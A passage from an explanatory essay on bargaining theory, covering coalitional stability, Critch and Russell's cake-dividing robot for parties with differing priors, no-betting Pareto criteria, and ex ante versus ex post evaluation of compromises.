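| A and B pair up | 6, 6, 2 | 6.33, 6.33, 2.33 | 12.67 |

Only the last division keeps A and B from leaving together. The middle row starts from what each charity could expect if it alone refused. Every charity gains by that standard too, but the standard doesn't account for two charities leaving together. A compromise can therefore break up even if it offers each party more than that party could expect by staying out alone.

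A compromise is coalitionally stable if no group can leave and guarantee all its members more than the compromise gives them. The core is the set of all stable outcomes. It may be empty, depending on what a group expects the parties it leaves behind to do. If C expects A and B to pair up when it leaves, it can count on only 2, and a division of 6, 6 and 3 is in the core. If C expects them to go back to working alone, it requires at least 4. A and B together still require 12, so the core is empty because the three would need 16 and have only 15.

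### When a stable compromise exists

Treutlein uses a theorem by Herbert Scarf to prove that the core is never empty when utilities are additively separable and a group that leaves expects the worst from the outsiders. This holds even without threats, if the group assumes that each outsider does whatever is worst for the group among the actions that could belong to a Pareto-optimal plan for that outsider alone or for some coalition containing it. If outsiders can also make threats, leaving becomes even less attractive, so every plan that was stable remains stable. Without additive separability, the core can be empty even when a group that leaves expects the worst.

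Separability doesn't guarantee a stable compromise if the outsiders respond by playing their Nash equilibrium actions. In a game that Treutlein constructs to prove this, players 1 and 2 share a goal but also have separate goals of their own, and player 3 benefits when they pursue the separate ones. The main possibilities are these:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pursues separate goals (Nash equilibrium) | 5 | 5 | 15 |
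| All three compromise | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| Players 1 and 2 pursue their shared goal | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The compromise gives everyone more than the Nash equilibrium does, but players 1 and 2 would rather leave and get 8 each. They will stay only under a plan that they can't both improve on by leaving, and every such plan gives player 3 at most 10. But if player 3 expects the other two to return to their separate goals when it leaves, it insists on at least 15, so no plan satisfies everyone. Treutlein takes this as strong evidence against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point, since the equilibrium ignores what two parties can do to a third by cooperating.

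Treutlein instead suggests setting the disagreement point at the best each party could achieve alone if the others responded in the worst way short of a threat. In this game that is 5 for every player. His theorem then implies that some stable plan leaves nobody below the disagreement point, but the Nash bargaining solution may choose a different plan. From that point, it gives the players 7, 7 and 11, and players 1 and 2 would still leave to get 8 each. The new disagreement point therefore doesn't by itself make the bargain stable, although he proposes it for that purpose.

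Stability can also conflict with the participation condition. In another of Treutlein's games, each of three players gets 3 by default. Players 1 and 2 can do a lot for player 3, who can do little for them. The Nash bargaining solution gives them about 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67, so everyone gains, but players 1 and 2 could secure 5 each without player 3. The core contains the outcome 5, 5 and 3, but every outcome in it gives player 3 exactly 3, so no stable plan offers player 3 a gain.

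Treutlein notes that the Nash bargaining solution is always stable if the disagreement point is already in the core. But no plan can improve on a core outcome for everyone at once, so no compromise meets the participation condition when compared with such a point.

Parties to superrational cooperation have a further reason to hesitate before excluding someone. Lukas Gloor, who wrote the CLR blog post, expects value systems to form clusters around shared priorities. He thinks it sounds reasonable to cooperate mostly with the values one knows best, since distant civilisations would probably do the same. Oesterheld, however, would exclude agents who don't cooperate superrationally at all, but he thinks adopting any narrower rule is evidence that others are excluding you by rules of their own.

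His worry can reverse the result of the charities' calculation. Suppose there are many such trios, and that agents with A's values hold each of the three positions equally often and all decide the same way. These agents average (6 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3 = 4.67 if the two stronger members always pair up, and 5 if all trios stay together and share equally. A should then stay, even though it would gain more in its own trio by leaving. This reasoning doesn't apply to agents whose values always put them in a strong position.

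In a single trio, C has to estimate what A and B will do if it refuses. C gets 2 if they pair up and 4 if they don't, so if it thinks they will pair up with probability p, it expects 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p outside the compromise. Suppose A and B offer C 2.8 and keep 6.1 each, slightly more than they could get as a pair. C should accept if it thinks the chance of them pairing up is more than 60 percent. If it thinks the chance is 30 percent, it expects 3.4 from refusing and should decline, even if A and B are ready to pair up and leave it with 2.

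## When the parties' prior beliefs differ

C misjudged A and B because it lacked information that they had. But two parties with the same information can still disagree because they started from different priors. Such a disagreement can give everyone an expected gain that they would not have if their beliefs matched. It can also prevent a deal that would have spared everyone a loss.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

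In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, which a robot will divide for them. Once it sees the cake, the robot can give it all to Alice, give it all to Bob, or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. But Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, while Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green, and each knows what the other believes.

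If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. Suppose they instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob also expects 27. If they would split the cake evenly without an agreement, the bet gives each of them an expected gain of 7, so it meets the participation condition.

The gain comes entirely from their disagreement. If they tossed a coin for the whole cake, each would expect only 15, less than the 20 from splitting it. Someone who gives their own colour a probability of p expects 30p from the bet, so the bet beats splitting for both of them only when each is more than two-thirds sure of their own colour.

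If one of them is less sure, an uneven bet may still benefit both. Suppose Alice is 80 percent sure of red and Bob is only 60 percent sure of green. Bob expects 18 from the original bet, so he refuses it. But the robot could give Bob the whole cake if it is green. If it is red, the robot could give Alice the whole cake 60 percent of the time and otherwise cut it in half. Alice then expects 20.8 and Bob 21.2, so both gain a little.

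Some bet is better for both Alice and Bob than splitting the cake if Alice's odds on red multiplied by Bob's odds on green exceed 4. The threshold is 4, or 2 × 2, because each of them loses twice as much by going from half a cake to none as they gain by going from half to a whole one. Alice's 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1 and Bob's 60 percent is odds of 3 to 2. These multiply to 6, so such a bet exists. If they agreed on the probability of red, their odds would always multiply to 1, and no bet could benefit them both.

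Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have already taken each other's opinions into account and still disagree. If doing so left each only 60 percent sure of their own colour, their odds would multiply to 2.25, and they should split the cake.

People can make such bets without setting out to gamble. Critch and Russell argue that a Pareto-optimal contract between parties with different beliefs will tend to settle bets between them. For instance, a partner who is confident that a venture will succeed may take a share of the profits, while a doubtful partner takes a fixed fee. *Universes can specialize*, a blog post about cooperation between agents in separate universes, suggests that disagreements about the prior may create opportunities for trade there too.

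### Why fixed weights rule out the bet

Suppose that nobody tells the robot to settle a bet. It waits until it has seen the cake and then maximises a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, with a weight of r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob. Its options have these values:

- The whole cake to Alice: 30r
- Half each: 20r + 20(1 − r) = 20
- The whole cake to Bob: 30(1 − r)

The colour doesn't appear in any of these values because neither Alice nor Bob cares about it. Whether the cake is red or green, the robot gives it to Alice if r is more than two-thirds, to Bob if r is less than one-third, and otherwise cuts it in half.

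The colour can affect the robot's choice only when two options tie. If r is exactly two-thirds, giving Alice the whole cake is as good as cutting it in half, and the robot could use the colour to decide between them. But it would never give Bob more than half, so he could not expect more than 20. Likewise, Alice could not expect more than 20 if r is exactly one-third. Critch and Russell conclude that no fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27, so every policy of this kind is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

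The robot fails to settle the bet because it calculates the bet's value only after seeing the cake. Before anyone saw the cake, the bet was worth 27 to Bob. Once the cake turns out to be red, giving it all to Alice doesn't benefit him, whoever's beliefs we use. The robot's only reason to do it is that Bob agreed to it when he thought red was unlikely.

### Weights that change with the evidence

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must shift the weights as the evidence comes in. Each party starts with some weight, and the robot multiplies it by the probability that this party's prior gave to what the robot has since observed. The robot also uses each party's own updated beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party. If o is what the robot has observed, it chooses the action a that maximises

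**w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[u₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[u₂ | o, a]**

Suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The weighted sum is 13.5 if Alice gets the whole cake, 10 if they split it and 1.5 if Bob gets it all, so the robot gives it to Alice. If the cake is green, the robot gives it to Bob by the same calculation.

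To see where the extra factors come from, start with the policy as a whole. If the parties can mix policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the utilities they expect before seeing the cake. Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times what she gets if the cake is red plus 0.1 times what she gets if it is green, and Bob's probabilities are the other way round. The part of the weighted sum that concerns a red cake is therefore

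0.9 · w₁ · u₁(red) + 0.1 · w₂ · u₂(red)

The robot's choice for a red cake doesn't affect its options for a green one, so it can maximise this part separately. Each party's weight in this part is its original weight multiplied by that party's probability of red.

The calculation resembles Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, but here the numbers measure how much each party's interests count. If three red cakes came in a row, and both parties treated the colours as independent, Alice's weight would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 relative to Bob's. If both had the same prior, every observation would multiply their weights by the same amount and the ratio would never change. Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum is therefore correct when the parties share a prior.

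The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, so it can't guarantee that anyone gains. The robot carries out the bet if Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11 of the total. But suppose she starts with a weight of 0.1 and Bob with 0.9. If the cake is green, Bob gets all of it. If it is red, both weights become 0.09, and the robot cuts the cake in half. That policy is Pareto-optimal, but Alice expects only 0.9 × 20 = 18 from it and should refuse.

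*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of this work, is about parties who might refuse a compromise. Critch's main example is two states deciding whether to share a powerful AI system. He warns that they may build rival systems if sharing isn't attractive enough. A policy that lets each state bet on its own forecasts raises what both expect to gain from sharing. But their forecasts also affect what each expects from competing, which can make a deal impossible.

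### Optimism that prevents a deal

Suppose two sides claim a prize worth 100, and fighting over it would cost each of them 10. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from fighting. Neither will accept less than 60, so together they demand at least 120, and no division of a prize worth 100 can satisfy them both.

If the sides think they will win with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they expect 100p₁ − 10 and 100p₂ − 10 from fighting. Both can gain from dividing the prize only if these amounts add up to less than 100, which means that p₁ + p₂ must be less than 1.2. At exactly 1.2, one division leaves both sides indifferent. Here are some examples:

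| Each side's own chance of winning | What each expects from fighting | What remains of the prize after both get that much |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | 30 and 30 | 40 |
| 50% and 50% | 40 and 40 | 20 |
| 60% and 50% | 50 and 40 | 10 |
| 60% and 60% | 50 and 50 | 0 |
| 70% and 70% | 60 and 60 | −20 |

If the sides agree about their chances, their probabilities of winning sum to 1, and a peaceful division always saves the 20 that fighting would cost. If both sides are optimistic, a deal is still possible as long as those probabilities sum to less than 1 + (c₁ + c₂)/V, where V is the value of the prize and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs of fighting. If fighting cost each side only 1, the limit would fall from 1.2 to 1.02, and a very small disagreement would prevent a deal.

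Mutual optimism would also prevent Tomasik's compromise between the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists, which was worth 60 to each side. If each side had put its own chance of victory at 70 percent, each would have expected 70 from fighting on and refused the compromise.

The disagreement rules out any fixed division, but the sides may accept a division that depends on who turns out to be right. Suppose they can hold a trial of strength that costs each of them 1, and both accept that whoever wins the trial would also have won the fight. If the winner of the trial takes the whole prize, each side expects 0.7 × 100 − 1 = 69, which is more than the 60 it expects from fighting. The loser also has a reason to hand over the prize, since it now believes it would lose the fight and still bear the cost of 10. They accept this deal for the same reason Alice and Bob accept theirs, but they first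 have to find a trial they both trust.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to splitting the cake, but they can't both be right about the colour. If they shared the same probability of red, Alice would prefer the bet only if that probability was above two-thirds, and Bob only if it was below one-third, so they couldn't both prefer it. Whatever probability they shared, the bet would be worth 30 to the two of them together, while splitting would be worth 40.

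In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls it "spurious unanimity" when people agree on what they prefer but disagree about the reasons. He criticises the principle that whatever everyone prefers is also better for society, because it treats these cases like those in which people agree on the reasons too. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides who agree to go to war because both are confident. With the figures above, both sides value fighting at 60 and prefer it to an equal division worth 50. No single estimate of the first side's chances would make both prefer fighting, because it would have to be above 60 percent for the first side and below 40 percent for the second.

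*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares a bet with an ordinary exchange. In the exchange, two people each have an apple and a banana. One would give two bananas for an apple and the other would give two apples for a banana, so they swap, and each ends up with two of their favourite fruit. In the bet, Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one-third. They bet their dollars on it, and each expects to end up with about $1.33.

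Swapping apples for bananas has the same equations as swapping dollars paid if oil is above $100 for dollars paid if it isn't. But the people who swap fruit needn't be mistaken about anything, whereas Ann and Bill can't both have the right probability. Gilboa and colleagues cite a remark by the economist Robert Aumann that it makes sense to ask an expert what probabilities to believe, but not what tastes to have.

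They therefore propose a stricter standard for when one plan improves on another, which they call no-betting Pareto dominance. Everyone affected must expect to gain by their own beliefs, and there must also be at least one set of probabilities by which they would all expect to gain if they shared it. When we compare a compromise with the disagreement point, the participation condition already imposes the first requirement. The second requirement excludes the cake bet and the oil bet.

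Parties who disagree can still pass this test. In another of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 percent chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30 percent but will provide the $1 million in return for half of the profit. His expected gain is 0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million. Both would gain if they agreed on any probability of success above one-sixth, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. Victoria and Paul's deal passes too, since both would gain if they shared the belief that each would keep the bargain.

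The shared belief needn't be one that anybody holds, so an outsider can apply the test by looking only at the parties' utilities. But this also makes the test easy to pass. Suppose the robot promises Alice and Bob a whole cake each if the cake turns out to be blue, which both think is impossible. If they shared the belief that the cake would almost certainly be blue, both would prefer the bet to splitting, so the bet now passes. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that anyone using the test must choose carefully which possibilities to include.

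### How much disagreement a bet requires

Even a slight disagreement can be enough for a bet. Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Multiple Priors*, restate a result of Dov Samet's about traders who value money in proportion to its amount. There is a zero-sum bet that all the traders expect to profit from if and only if their beliefs could not have come from a common prior.

An outsider can also exploit the disagreement. When Ann and Bill bet a dollar each, they reveal that each thinks their own side is more likely to win. If they had more money, a bookmaker could offer them both another bet at even odds, charge each a small fee, and profit whatever happened to the price of oil. Gilboa and colleagues prove more generally that when a trade fails their test, an outsider who knows the traders' utility functions can design a further bet that the traders will accept, even without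 knowing their exact probabilities.

These results assume that each trader assigns one exact probability to each relevant event. Kajii and Ui also consider traders who have a range of probabilities and judge each trade by the least favourable one. Suppose a contract pays $1 if oil rises above $100. If Ann thinks the probability is somewhere between 40 and 70 percent, she will only buy the contract for less than 40 cents. If Bill's range is 30 to 60 percent, he won't sell it for less than 60 cents. No price suits them both, so they don't trade even though their beliefs differ.

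Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who don't reason with single probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bill have already bet $10 on the price of oil, and both now think the probability of a price above $100 is somewhere between 30 and 70 percent. Using the probability least favourable to them, each expects 0.3 × $10 − 0.7 × $10 = −$4, so both would like to cancel the bet. But by any single probability, cancelling can't benefit both, because whatever one gains the other loses. Their agreement to stop betting therefore fails the no-betting test. Kajii and Ui observe more generally that traders who dislike this kind of uncertainty can gain by reducing it, even if they share a range of beliefs.

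### Joining a deal and approving of it

Whether Alice should join the cake bet depends on her own beliefs. But an outsider deciding whether to allow or enforce the bet has to choose which beliefs to use.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a way to judge such bets without deciding who is right. The paper begins with a bet between Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90 percent sure that it contained natural down, while Wilson gave this a 10 percent chance. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100. They had to cut the pillow open to settle the bet, and the winner would buy a new one for $50. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35, but whoever won, together they would lose the $50 spent on the new pillow.

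By Stiglitz's beliefs, the bet was worth $35 to him and −$85 to Wilson, so both would have done better if Wilson had given Stiglitz $80 and left the pillow alone. By Wilson's beliefs, both would have done better if Stiglitz had given Wilson $80. For any belief in between, some other payment would have been better for both than the bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues call a plan belief-neutral inefficient if, for every belief between those of the parties, some alternative makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A plan is belief-neutral efficient if no such alternative exists for any of those beliefs.

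The cake bet is inefficient by this criterion. By Alice's beliefs, it is worth 27 to her and 3 to Bob. If the robot instead ignored the colour, giving Alice the whole cake 70 percent of the time and cutting it in half otherwise, she would still expect 27, but Bob would expect 6. Similar alternatives exist for Bob's beliefs and for every belief in between. The weaker no-betting criterion doesn't count the bet as an improvement on splitting, but it doesn't rank splitting above the bet either, because both parties prefer the bet.

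The parties' judgment and an outsider's can differ in either direction:

| Plan | Compared with | By the parties' own beliefs | By a belief they could share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake bet | Splitting the cake | Each gains 7 | At least one loses |
| Pillow bet | No bet | Each gains $35 | They lose $50 between them |
| Agnes and Barry's company | No investment | Both gain | Both gain if success is more than one-sixth likely |
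| Dividing the prize equally | Fighting | Each loses 10 | Both gain if each side's chance of winning is between 40% and 60% |

An outsider could therefore have good reason to want the two sides to divide the prize, since fighting would waste 20 under any belief they might share. But neither side would voluntarily agree to an equal division. The outsider would have to change their beliefs, increase the losses from fighting, or impose the division.

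To recommend overruling anyone, Brunnermeier and colleagues also need the outsider to be sure that some of the parties' beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence. They cite evidence that people invest heavily in companies close to their own profession and tend to lose money by doing so, which is hard to explain as caution or inside knowledge. They explicitly exclude people who merely started from different priors. If Alice and Bob have both reasoned properly from different priors, the outsider can still calculate that their bet is inefficient, but lacks the premise that would justify interfering.

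Alice herself may object to the bet if she cares about Bob. By her beliefs, it raises her utility from 20 to 27 but lowers his from 20 to 3. If she cared about his utility half as much as her own, the bet would be worth 7 − 0.5 × 17 = −1.5 to her, and she would decline. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe the harm that each bettor expects the other to suffer as a kind of externality, though one of the three disagrees with this use of the word.

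### The case for respecting each party's beliefs

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why society should stop two willing investors from betting against each other if the bet harms nobody else. In the pillow example, the bettors owned the pillow and agreed to pay for a new one. By any shared belief, the bet made at least one of them worse off, but both knew they disagreed and accepted the risk. Anyone who wants to stop them has to explain why their consent isn't enough, and Brunnermeier and colleagues can do so only by showing that the consent rested on a distorted belief.

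Duffie also questions whether there is a good reason to treat beliefs differently from the other things that make people willing to take risks. One investor may buy a risky share because he is optimistic about it, and another because he doesn't mind losing. A rule against trades based on disagreement would restrict only the optimist. Gilboa and colleagues can reply that optimism may be mistaken, while a taste for risk can't be. But they admit that this reply assumes a particular view of probability. Some theorists regard a person's probabilities as just part of a mathematical description of that person's choices. On that view, probabilities are no more right or wrong than tastes, and the distinction between the fruit and oil examples disappears. If probabilities were instead objective quantities that everyone could measure, reasonable people would soon agree on them and the test would be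 unnecessary. Gilboa and colleagues take a middle position, that people can be wrong about probabilities nobody can measure.

Enforcement is a more practical difficulty. Duffie doubts that regulators can tell a trade based on disagreement from one made to reduce a risk. According to a 2015 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he worries that trading would slow down and people would find it harder to protect themselves against losses if dealers or regulators had to work out why each customer wanted to trade. This is an objection to any rule that depends on motives. The no-betting test avoids part of the problem because it requires no knowledge of anyone's motives or beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues imagine that a regulator might require the parties to a large financial swap to present a single belief by which none of them would lose.

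*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* makes a more general argument against interfering, based on three conditions for a consistent regulator:

- The regulator never objects to a trade between people with identical beliefs.
- If it accepts several unrelated trades, each between people with identical beliefs, it also accepts them as a package.
- If it accepts two unrelated trades as a package, it accepts each of them separately.

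The paper proves that the only policy that satisfies all three conditions is to allow every trade. Anyone who wants to prohibit the pillow bet must therefore reject at least one condition. The last seems the easiest to doubt, since a regulator might accept a package because one part makes up for a fault in the other. But a regulator who rejects it will sometimes allow two people to make a pair of unrelated trades but forbid them to make just one of the two.

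Brunnermeier and colleagues' criterion is also inconclusive for many trades, and in those cases they advise the outsider not to intervene. For example, it would be inconclusive if Wilson had thought that the pillow was probably full of poison, and that removing the poison would bring a benefit of $100. Cutting the pillow open would then have done more good than harm by his beliefs, but would still have wasted a pillow by Stiglitz's.

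### One belief for the whole group

Some decisions can't be left to individual bargains. A country must either build nuclear power plants or not, whatever its citizens believe about the risks. Gilboa and colleagues recount that Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), and later Mongin (1995), proved that a group can't, in general, combine its members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and their utilities into one weighted sum while also respecting every unanimous preference.

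The conflict arises in the cake example if the robot plans with a single probability of red and fixed weights for Alice and Bob. Whichever numbers it uses, it will rate some policy that ignores the colour at least as highly as the bet. If it weights Alice and Bob equally, it will always cut the cake in half, although both of them would rather bet. Critch and Russell's robot can carry out the bet because it judges Alice's interests by her probabilities and Bob's by his, rather than forming a single belief about the colour.

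In an earlier 2004 paper with Samet, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a different solution, which requires the group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree about the relevant probabilities. Under this weaker requirement, the group can average its members' beliefs and utilities. With equal weights, Alice and Bob's robot would put the chance of red at 50 percent and split the cake. It could ignore their shared preference for the bet because they disagree about the chance of red.

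Averaging doesn't help if everyone is wrong in the same direction. *Robust Social Planning* (2025), which builds on the work of Brunnermeier and colleagues, studies how a planner should choose among conflicting beliefs when it worries that they may all be distorted. Such a planner may have good reasons to use a belief that none of the parties holds. But if the parties can refuse its plan, each will still judge the plan by their own beliefs. Alice and Bob would accept an equal split if they would otherwise get no cake. They would both refuse it if each already had a firm offer as good as the bet, worth 27 by their own beliefs.

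## Judging a compromise before or after new information arrives

Alice and Bob each expect 27 from their bet, but only until they see the cake. If it is red, Bob knows he will get nothing and would rather cut it in half. Such a change of mind doesn't require different priors, because whenever people who agree about every probability insure one another, a deal they were glad to make turns out badly for one of them.

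### Two farmers and a flood

Suppose Ines and Joel farm on opposite banks of a river. Each year the river floods one bank, and both farmers think each bank is equally likely to flood. The dry farm harvests 49 tonnes and the flooded farm only 1 tonne. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the tonnes of grain they end up with, so the first few tonnes matter most. Without a deal, each farmer has an even chance of a utility of 7 or 1, so their expected utility is 4. If they agree to pool their harvests and take 25 tonnes each, both are certain of a utility of 5.

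Economists distinguish three stages at which a party might judge such a deal: ex ante, when nobody has private information; interim, when each party knows only its own; and ex post, when everyone knows everything. As an example of the interim stage, suppose Ines privately surveys her embankment. Beforehand, she thinks a good result and a bad result are equally likely. A good result would raise her estimated chance of staying dry to 80 percent, and a bad one would lower it to 20 percent.

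| Stage | What Ines knows | No deal | Deal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | Nothing yet | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Interim | Her embankment is sound | 5.8 | 5 | −0.8 |
| Interim | Her embankment is weak | 2.2 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Ex post | Her farm stayed dry | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| Ex post | Her farm flooded | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Write gᵢ(s) for party i's gain from the compromise if s is true, and tᵢ for whatever party i privately learns. The participation condition then has three forms:

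- Ex ante: **Σₛ pᵢ(s) · gᵢ(s) > 0**
- Interim: **Σₛ pᵢ(s | tᵢ) · gᵢ(s) > 0**, for every tᵢ that party i might learn
- Ex post: **gᵢ(s) > 0**, for every s

Each form is stricter than the one before it. Ines's ex ante gain of 1 is the average of her two interim gains, −0.8 and 2.8, and also of her two ex post gains, −2 and 4. If every number in an average is positive, the average is positive too, so a deal that meets the condition at a later stage also meets it earlier. But a deal can meet the condition at an earlier stage and fail it later, as the table shows.

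Ordinary insurance contracts fail the ex post form. If there is no fire, the householder would have been better off without the policy, and if the house burns down, the insurer would have been. Both can still be right to sign. The blog post *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game* makes the same distinction for strategies. A strategy is ex ante optimal if it is best given the agent's uncertainty when choosing it, and ex post optimal if it turns out to make the agent better off than the alternatives would have.

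Holmström and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish three matching notions of efficiency. A plan is efficient at a given stage if, given what the parties know then, no other feasible plan would be better for someone and worse for no one. Here the order of strictness is reversed, and ex ante efficiency is the strictest. A plan that helps someone in some state of the world and harms no one in any state would also have been preferred in advance, so every ex ante efficient plan is efficient ex post. But an ex post efficient plan can be inefficient ex ante. For example, once the river has flooded, leaving each farmer with their own harvest is efficient, because moving any grain would make the dry farmer worse off. Before the flood, the same plan is inefficient, because both farmers would rather agree to pool their harvests.

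### The remote-controlled cake maker

The difference between the stages can decide which compromise the parties should choose, as well as whether they should join one. In an example of Oesterheld's, two agents will share the output of a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake. On day one they don't know which flavour. On day two they find out, and each gets two buttons but can press only one of them. The first sends a unit of cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 1.2 units to the other agent. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry:

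**u₁ = 2s + v, u₂ = s + 2v**

Suppose both flavours are equally likely. Without a compromise, each agent sends itself one unit, which is worth 2 if the machine makes its favourite flavour and 1 if it doesn't. Each therefore expects 1.5.

On day one the agents' positions are symmetrical, so Oesterheld has them agree to maximise the plain sum u₁ + u₂. If the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 sends 1.2 units to agent 2, because this adds 2.4 to the sum, while keeping a unit would add only 1. Agent 2 keeps its own cake, because this adds 2, while giving it away would add only 1.2. Agent 2 ends up with 2.2 units, worth 4.4, and agent 1 gets nothing. If the machine makes strawberry, the same calculation gives agent 1 all the cake. Each agent therefore expects 2.2, a gain of 0.7.

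They could instead agree that each will always send its cake to the other. Each then gets 1.2 units whatever the flavour, which are worth 2.4 or 1.2 to it, for an expected value of 1.8.

| Plan | Strawberry (agent 1, agent 2) | Vanilla (agent 1, agent 2) | Each expects on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Each always sends to the other | 2.4, 1.2 | 1.2, 2.4 | 1.8 |
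| Maximise the plain sum | 4.4, 0 | 0, 4.4 | 2.2 |

The exchange gives both agents a gain whichever flavour appears. Maximising the sum is certain, even on day one, to leave one agent worse off than with no compromise. Both agents still prefer it on day one, because each has an equal chance of gaining 2.4 or losing 1, with the loss coming if the machine makes the flavour that agent likes less.

If the agents wait until day two to bargain, and the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 has no reason to accept the plain sum. Oesterheld suggests that 2u₁ + u₂ would then be a more natural compromise utility function, because variance normalisation would select it. With only vanilla available, this function values a unit of cake at 2 whoever eats it. Sending 1.2 units is always better than keeping 1, so both agents send. Before they know the flavour, both agents expect 0.4 less from bargaining on day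 two than from the plain sum.

The agents can do slightly better than the exchange, while still protecting both of them, by using a random draw to let the one who likes the flavour more keep its own cake one time in six. If the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 then expects exactly 1, the same as without a compromise, and agent 2 expects about 2.73. On day one each expects about 1.87. No plan can give both agents more than that unless one of them expects a loss once it knows the flavour. With that protection, they can therefore gain at most about 0.37 each, roughly half of the 0.7 they can gain without it.

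### Fixing the terms before the game is known

Oesterheld points to a blog post by Stuart Armstrong, *If you don't know the name of the game*, which makes a related point with a game much like the cake maker. Armstrong considers parties who will have to bargain but don't yet know over what. They could wait for each game and then apply a standard rule, such as the Nash bargaining solution or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without making the other worse off). Armstrong argues that settling games one at a time can leave both parties with less than they could have expected. In his view, they should instead agree in advance how much a unit of one party's utility counts against a unit of the other's, and then maximise the weighted sum of their utilities in whatever game they play.

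The cake maker example shows why. If the agents apply either rule on day two, once they know the flavour, they choose the exchange, and each expects 1.8. If they apply either rule on day one to complete plans for both flavours, they choose the plain sum, and each expects 2.2. Each rule picks an efficient plan for the problem it is applied to, but bargaining separately for each flavour excludes the most valuable trade, in which agent 1 promises its vanilla in return for agent 2's strawberry. Only one promise will fall due, so the agents must exchange them before they know which.

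The day-one agreement takes new information into account, because the flavour determines which button each agent presses. Only the exchange rate between their utilities stays fixed. One can still object that people should revise their agreements when they learn something new. Agent 1 may say on the vanilla day that its only remaining reason to give up its cake is a promise it made in ignorance. But if the agents let the flavour change the exchange rate as well, each would do better on its bad day and worse on its good one, and the losses would outweigh the gains.

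*Gains from trade*, a blog post about bargaining between parties of very unequal power, applies this reasoning to strangers. It proposes measuring each party's utility on a scale where 0 is what the party would get without a deal and 1 is what it would get if it controlled all the other's decisions. The parties then maximise the sum. A galaxy-wide republic that meets a slug with a single leaf would gain almost nothing by controlling the slug, so the rule scales up the republic's utility and the republic keeps nearly everything.

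The rule sometimes selects a deal from which one party loses. For example, the best available outcome might be worth ½ to one party and −¼ to the other. According to the post, a party that doesn't know whom it will meet is about equally likely to be on either side of such a deal, so it expects to gain (½ − ¼) ÷ 2 = ⅛. Allowing only deals from which nobody loses would protect the party from the loss of ¼ but deny it the larger gain of ½.

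That argument depends on the party's prior. When both parties value resources in proportion to their amount, the rule gives everything to whichever party brought more. A commenter on the post imagined that Alice is equally likely to meet Carol, who has slightly more than she does, or Dave, who has almost nothing. If Alice has 10 units, Carol 11 and Dave 1, Alice would end up with 0 after meeting Carol or 11 after meeting Dave, so she expects 5.5 under the rule and 10 without it. The post's author replied that the argument was meant for parties in maximum ignorance, and agreed that Alice would prefer another rule.

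A rule fixed in advance can also distort what the parties do before it applies. Another commenter points out that if Alice has 12 units and is about to bargain with Carol, who has 10, Alice should turn down a gift of 1 unit for herself and 5 for Carol. The gift would make both richer, but Carol would then have 15 units to Alice's 13, and the rule would give Carol everything.

### How early information can destroy a deal

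Public information that arrives before the parties reach an agreement can leave all of them worse off in expectation, because they can no longer insure against what it reveals. Hirshleifer (1971) showed this in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, and economists call it the Hirshleifer effect.

Suppose that before Ines and Joel agree to pool their harvests, a perfectly reliable forecaster announces which bank will flood. The farmer who will stay dry then has no reason to share, so one ends up with 7 and the other with 1. Before the announcement, each therefore expects only 4, instead of the 5 they could have if the forecaster kept quiet. Both farmers should want to prevent the forecast, even though it is accurate and free.

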